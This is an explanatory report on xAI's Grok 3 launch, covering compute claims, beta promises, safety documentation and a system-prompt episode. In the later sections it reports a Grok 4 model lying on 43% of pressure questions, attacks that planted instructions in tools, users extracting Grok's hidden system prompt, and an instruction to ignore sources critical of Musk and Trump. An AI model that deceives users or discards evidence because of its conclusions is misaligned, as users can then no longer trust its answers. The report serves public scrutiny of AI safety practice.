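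Another way to estimate training compute is to multiply the number of parameters by the number of training tokens and then by six, since each token takes about six operations per parameter. Karpathy wanted this calculation for GPT-2, whose 1.5 billion parameters and about 100 billion training tokens give roughly 10²¹ FLOP. The same calculation can't be done for Grok 3 from xAI's announcement, which gave neither its parameter count nor its token count.

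Where a developer has published too little for either method, the research organisation Epoch AI estimates compute from test scores. It fits curves relating compute to scores for models whose compute it knows, then finds the compute that would match the new model's results. When it checked this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

Epoch AI's figures allow a test of both compute claims:

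| Model | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Grok 3's compute as a multiple | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 1 | Hardware, time and company statements |
| Grok 2 | 3.0 × 10²⁵ | 15 | Hardware, time and company statements |
| GPT-4o | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 12 | Test scores |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 13 | Test scores |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 12 | Parameters and training data |

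The estimates support Musk's comparison with Grok 2, which may have understated the difference. But the estimates for both Grok models rely partly on statements by xAI and Musk, so they are not a fully independent check.

The broader claim in xAI's post is plausible but much less certain. If Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4o is off by its average error, the multiple could be as low as about 5.5 or as high as about 27, instead of 12. One early commenter called xAI's sentence "highly misleading" and estimated Grok 3 at about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, only three times GPT-4o's compute. Epoch AI also gives no figure for o1 or Gemini 2.0 Pro, which a reader in February 2025 would have counted among the state-of-the-art models.

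There is no agreed way to measure Musk's claimed tenfold gain in capability. It cannot mean ten times the test score, because a tenth of Grok 3's score on GPQA Diamond would be far below the 25% that random guessing would earn on questions with four options. On Chatbot Arena, it could mean winning ten votes for every one lost, which would require Grok 2 to be 400 points below Grok 3, at about 1000. Counting errors, or measuring the length of task a model can finish, could give different multiples. The claim also does not follow from the compute figures. Under the usual scaling laws, each tenfold increase in compute produces a roughly similar improvement in performance, and Mollick interpreted Grok 3's early results this way.

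### Colossus

In a cluster such as Colossus, each chip handles a small part of the work and must constantly exchange results with the others. Adding chips therefore raises the hardware cost and also makes the networking and software harder to build, which is why xAI had to rewrite much of its training software to reach 100,000 chips.

Several press reports said that xAI had trained Grok 3 on 200,000 chips. In its own post, xAI said it trained Grok 3 on Colossus, but mentioned the "200,000 GPU cluster" only as where it was preparing to train even larger models. xAI probably did most of the pretraining on about 100,000 chips and had expanded the cluster by the time of the launch. Some of the later training may have used the extra chips.

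### Did scaling pay, or did xAI overpay?

Grok 3's large leads without Think seem to support the view that more computation still produces better models. Lambert thought the simplest explanation was that scaling had helped, and Mollick saw no "obvious secret sauce" beyond talent and chips.

The less flattering reading is that xAI needed far more compute than its rivals to match them. Epoch AI's list of models trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP includes none of DeepSeek's, which puts each of them below about a fortieth of Grok 3's total. Yet Karpathy found Grok 3 with Think only slightly better than DeepSeek's R1. Lambert judged that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google still trained models more efficiently than xAI. He compared Grok 3 with Nvidia's Nemotron 340B, which had beaten the much smaller Llama 3 70B but found few users because the improvement was not worth the extra cost.

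These readings are compatible, because extra compute can improve a model even if another company could have got the same result with less. But Grok 3 is weak evidence of how much of the gain came from compute, because xAI also made other changes between Grok 2 and Grok 3, including adding large-scale reinforcement learning. A clean test would need a smaller model trained on the same data by the same methods, and xAI did not publish one. Lambert himself acknowledged that most of the improvement might have come from techniques other than scale.

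The second reading looks stronger as a judgement of xAI's position in February 2025. A company that needs ten times the compute to reach the frontier can be overtaken once more efficient competitors build clusters of the same size. This reading doesn't undermine the claim that Grok 3 was the smartest model, since users get the same answers however much compute the training used.

Some of Grok's abilities may also have come from OpenAI's models. On 30 April 2026, during the trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, one of the company's lawyers asked him whether xAI had distilled OpenAI's models, meaning used their output to train its own. WIRED's *Elon Musk Seemingly Admits xAI Has Used OpenAI’s Models* reports that Musk answered that AI companies generally did this and, when the lawyer asked if that meant yes, replied "Partly". TechRound cites a Reuters report that he also said it was standard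 practice to use other AIs to "validate your AI", which could mean checking a model rather than training it.

Musk's reported testimony does not identify which version of Grok he meant. Semafor's *Elon Musk admits xAI distilled OpenAI models* (2026) reports that xAI distilled "to some extent", without naming a model or a date. By then xAI had released several successors to Grok 3, so the admission could concern any of these models. If it does cover Grok 3, some of the model's performance came from OpenAI's work rather than from Colossus, and the case for scaling is weaker than it looked.

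## What the beta promised and what it left undocumented

Developers release a beta before the software is finished, usually so that early users can find faults. Grok 3 was less finished than most betas, because xAI was still training it while charging people to use it. The label meant that buyers should expect mistakes and that xAI could change the model from week to week. Three days after the livestream, anyone could use Grok 3 for free, so the beta was effectively a public release.

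xAI kept only a partial public record of these changes. Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) scored what xAI had disclosed about the model by December 2025. In Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report*, xAI gets a point for keeping a log of new features but none for explaining how it labels and retires versions.

### What arrived, and when

xAI promised an API "in the coming weeks", and it arrived in April 2025, about seven weeks after the post. AIN's *Elon Musk's xAI makes its flagship Grok 3 model available via API* (2025) lists these prices per million tokens:

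| Model | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | $3 | $15 |
| Grok 3, faster version | $5 | $25 |
| Grok 3 mini | $0.30 | $0.50 |
| Grok 3 mini, faster version | $0.60 | $4 |

In February, Interconnects expected the API prices to show whether a model as large as Grok 3 was worth its cost. Grok 3 was priced about the same as Anthropic's new Claude 3.7 Sonnet and higher than Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the better reputation on popular benchmarks. However, a model's price does not show what it costs to run.

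The promise covered both sizes of the model, with and without reasoning. But Microsoft's *Grok 3* (2025), an entry in its model catalogue for business customers, lists Grok 3 as a "non-reasoning model". xAI seems to have offered reasoning through the API only in Grok 3 mini. That would explain why the 93.3% score on AIME 2025 still comes only from xAI. Anyone wanting to reproduce it would have had to collect 64 answers to each of 30 questions, or 1,920 in all, through the chatbot.

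xAI also claimed a context window of 1 million tokens, eight times that of its earlier models. The context window is the amount of text a model can take into account at once. The API stopped at 131,072 tokens, or roughly 97,500 words, according to AIN. That is about an eighth of the promised figure, which puts Grok 3 back where xAI's earlier models already were. Microsoft gave the same limit in June. Long inputs are expensive to process, so xAI may have capped a model that could handle more. But its only published result on long texts, the LOFT score, came from a test at 128,000 tokens and tells nobody how well Grok 3 would cope with a million.

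Musk pulled voice mode from the launch because it was "still a little patchy" and predicted a delay of about a week, Axios reported. It reached iPhone users roughly when he predicted. Big Brain never reached the public, and xAI had already left it out of the written announcement two days after the livestream. The company had also promised business customers DeepSearch through the API. The closest match Stanford CRFM found in the change log is Live Search, which lets a program's queries draw on selected data sources.

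xAI did not promise to release Grok 3's weights, the parameters that would let other people run and study the model on their own computers. At the livestream Musk promised this only for Grok 2, in the coming months, as heise online reported. xAI released Grok 2.5 that August under a licence that restricts commercial use. Grok 3 appears to have remained closed.

### How much of the reasoning users could read

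xAI's claim that the mind of Grok 3 (Think) was "completely open" clashed with Musk's own statement, reported by Techzine, that the app hid some of the reasoning. Users could see most of it, according to Built In, and some early users reported that the whole text was visible. One complaint was that it scrolled past too fast to be as useful as the reasoning DeepSeek's R1 displayed.

These accounts may all be accurate. xAI could have stopped hiding text between the livestream and the post, or users could have mistaken an edited text for a complete one, since a missing passage is hard to notice when the rest reads smoothly. Grok 3 was fairly open by the standards of early 2025, when OpenAI showed users only summaries of its models' reasoning. But "mind" was too strong a word even if xAI hid nothing, because the steps a model writes out can omit things that influenced its answer.

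### A safety framework for later models

xAI's post contains one sentence on safety, in a passage about future plans. Having released its Risk Management Framework (RMF) the week before, the company was "particularly interested in accelerating progress in scalable oversight and adversarial robustness during training". Scalable oversight means supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily check for themselves. Adversarial robustness is a model's ability to withstand inputs designed to make it misbehave. xAI was stating a research interest here, and it gave no safety test result for Grok 3.

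The framework (xAI, 2025) was an eight-page draft dated 10 February. It covered malicious use and loss of control over the AI. On malicious use, xAI focused on requests that carried a real risk of more than 100 deaths, or over $1 billion in damage, from weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It planned to test models before release on six benchmarks of dangerous knowledge and skills, and to have internal and outside testers attack the safeguards. xAI would consider the safeguards adequate only if the model's scores stayed within set thresholds.

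xAI had not yet chosen those thresholds. The draft has "X%" where each number should be, with an example underneath. For a test of practical virology the example is 15%, although expert virologists averaged 22.1% and the best models of January 2025 scored 35.4%. A capable model could presumably stay under 15% only by refusing to answer, so the test would have measured its safeguards as well as its knowledge. The draft also left room to release a model that exceeded a threshold if the benefits seemed to outweigh the risks.

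xAI's announcement mentioned only one safety document, a draft framework that did not cover Grok 3. xAI expected the framework to apply to "future models not currently in development", and Grok 3 was a week from launch when xAI published the draft. Stanford CRFM also read the framework as excluding Grok 3 and gave xAI no credit for the risks and safeguards listed in it.

On 20 February, the day free users got Grok 3, xAI (2025) reissued the draft with the same scope and one notable addition, which allowed Grok to answer dangerous requests if the information was already easy to find, such as through an internet search. This is defensible, because refusing to repeat what is in a textbook protects nobody, but a chatbot can also gather and organise scattered facts that would take a person much longer to assemble.

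xAI had promised an updated framework within three months. It missed that deadline, according to Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, who cites a watchdog group called The Midas Project. In a version dated 20 August, xAI (2025) dropped the restriction to future models and applied the framework to "AI models such as Grok". By then Grok 4 had been out for six weeks.

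### The missing model card

A model card, or system card, is a developer's report on a model's performance, limitations and potential dangers. Nolan (2025) writes in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports* that leading companies typically publish one alongside a major model so that researchers and policymakers can assess the model.

xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is a fair example of the contents. With its safeguards on, Grok 4 answered almost none of the harmful requests in xAI's main test. Attackers who planted instructions in its tools succeeded 2% of the time, and it lied on 43% of questions in a test that pressures models to be dishonest. The card also has results on biology, chemistry and hacking with the safeguards removed, and a short account of the training data.

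xAI appears never to have published a model card for Grok 3. Stanford CRFM found no risk test results, no named outside testers and no list of the safeguards in use, though it gave xAI a point for publishing capability scores. The company did know the format. xAI's *Model card* for Grok-1 dates from November 2023, and xAI directed readers to it in that model's launch post. It has only five rows and no safety results, but it does list the model's limitations and mention adversarial testing with early users. Grok 3 was a far stronger model and launched with less safety documentation than that.

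The Grok 4 card, dated 20 August 2025, seems to be the first from xAI with safety results. It is also the closest thing to an official finding about Grok 3, because xAI wrote in it that previous generations of Grok had been willing to facilitate serious crime and vulnerable to hijacking through planted instructions. The company did not name the versions, but Grok 3 was the generation immediately before Grok 4. xAI's documentation then improved. Its *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) has the same date as the model's release, and the company was still issuing cards for Grok 4.6 in 2026.

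### Was it acceptable to sell an undocumented model?

Critics argue that xAI sold a frontier model to the public when outsiders could not tell what the company had tested it for or what the results were. They also argue that people who cannot see the tests cannot judge the risks. If they are right, xAI exposed the public to risks that only the company could estimate.

xAI can hardly dispute the first premise, since it was advertising the smartest AI on Earth. The second is also true, but missing documents do not prove that there were no tests. When Grok 4 came out without a card in July 2025, Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, replied that the company had tested it for dangerous capabilities. He gave no details of the results, Nolan reports. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the lack of reporting "reckless" and wondered which tests xAI had run and whether it had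 run them properly. Only published results could have settled that.

The third premise is too strong, because outsiders could judge some of the risks, though not the most serious ones. They could try the chatbot, and testers quickly got harmful answers from Grok 3. This was good evidence that its safeguards were weak, but poorer evidence of how dangerous the model was, because an alarming answer can be wrong or useless in practice, and finding out takes experts and controlled tests. Outsiders also had no API for running large numbers of tests until April.

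xAI owed the public this information because it had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. These include being open about a model's capabilities, its inappropriate uses and the outcome of risk assessments. On 19 February 2025, the same day as xAI's post, The Midas Project (2025) reported that most of the sixteen signatories, including xAI, had not fully kept their promises.

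One defence of the launch is that xAI could correct a closed model after release, which is impossible once people have downloaded the weights. VentureBeat reported that Linus Ekenstam, a user who had complained publicly about dangerous answers, later said xAI had added safeguards, though people could still get around some of them. But such repairs depend on someone reporting a fault before anyone exploits it, and they do not affect answers already given.

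The conduct of xAI's rivals is a better defence. These products all came out within four weeks of one another:

| Product | Released | Safety document |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3-mini | 31 January 2025 | Same day |
| OpenAI deep research | 2 February 2025 | 25 February 2025 |
| xAI Grok 3 | 17 February 2025 | None |
| Anthropic Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | Same day |

In its card for o3-mini, OpenAI rated the model a medium risk for persuasion, autonomy and help with weapons of mass destruction, and a low risk for hacking. Anthropic explained in its card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet why it thought its existing level of safeguards was enough. Deep research complicates the critics' case, because OpenAI sold it for about three weeks before documenting it. Google was also late, and had still not published a card for Gemini 2.5 Pro on 9 April, Fortune (2025) reported. So xAI was not the only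 company to release a product before documenting it. But OpenAI at first limited deep research to subscribers paying $200 a month and did eventually publish a card, while xAI made Grok 3 available for free and published no card.

Nathan Lambert argued in Interconnects that the established companies had been holding back better models, partly for safety testing, and that competition from DeepSeek and xAI would push them to release sooner. He thought users would benefit from faster releases, but that the turn away from safety could do meaningful harm. The benefit to users is a reason to keep testing short, but it does not justify saying nothing about the tests, because in the days after the launch xAI could have written up whatever testing it had done. Buyers had even more reason to want that information if xAI had done very little testing.

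In mid-2025, neither the United States nor the United Kingdom had passed a law regulating frontier AI, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025). California's SB 53 would now require a large developer launching a model like Grok 3 to publish a safety framework. By the day of release, the developer would also have to publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments and of any part outside evaluators played in them. xAI (2025) wrote in December 2025 that its current framework complies with the law.

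### The instruction to ignore sources about Musk and Trump

Within a week of the launch, a problem in Grok's system prompt cast doubt on Musk's promise of a "maximally truth-seeking" AI. A system prompt is the set of standing instructions that a developer gives a model before every conversation.

In its first days, Grok 3 named its owner, Elon Musk, as the biggest spreader of misinformation on X, and told some users that he or Donald Trump deserved the death penalty. xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin called the death-penalty answers a "really terrible and bad failure". xAI added an instruction to stop Grok from commenting on the subject, according to The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025). By 23 February, users had found another line in the prompt that told Grok to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation".

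Babuschkin confirmed that the line was real. He blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI and "hadn't fully absorbed xAI's culture yet", according to Nolan (2025), *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*. He said that the employee had made the change without asking anyone, that Musk had no part in it, and that xAI reversed it as soon as users pointed it out. VentureBeat reported that Benjamin De Kraker, a former xAI engineer, publicly asked whether people could really change the prompt without review. Babuschkin said the review before a larger update had missed the change, which is not much more reassuring than having no review.

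An instruction to discard sources because of what they conclude is incompatible with seeking the truth, whoever wrote it, since it settles the answer regardless of the evidence. The rest of the episode reflects better on xAI. Grok 3's earlier answers suggest that the company had not trained it to protect Musk, and users caught the new line quickly because they could get Grok to reveal its prompt. Babuschkin took this as a sign that "the system is working as it should". The Decoder pointed out that the prompt also told Grok never to reveal its instructions. Babuschkin said this was only meant to stop the model from reciting them unasked, which is believable, since xAI did little to stop users from extracting them.

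xAI continued to rely on the system prompt for safety, and in the Grok 4 card it described the prompt's instructions as its primary safeguard against tendencies such as deception and political bias. A company can improve such instructions within hours, but a single employee may be able to undo them just as fast.

By 13 April, when asked who spread the most misinformation on X, both Grok 2 and Grok 3 had stopped naming Musk or Trump and replied that this was difficult to identify. They gave the same answer when The Decoder rephrased the question, which the publication took as a sign that the change was deliberate. Caution is defensible because there is no agreed way to measure who spreads the most misinformation. But without a record of what xAI had changed and why, users could not tell whether the company was making Grok more careful or protecting Musk.
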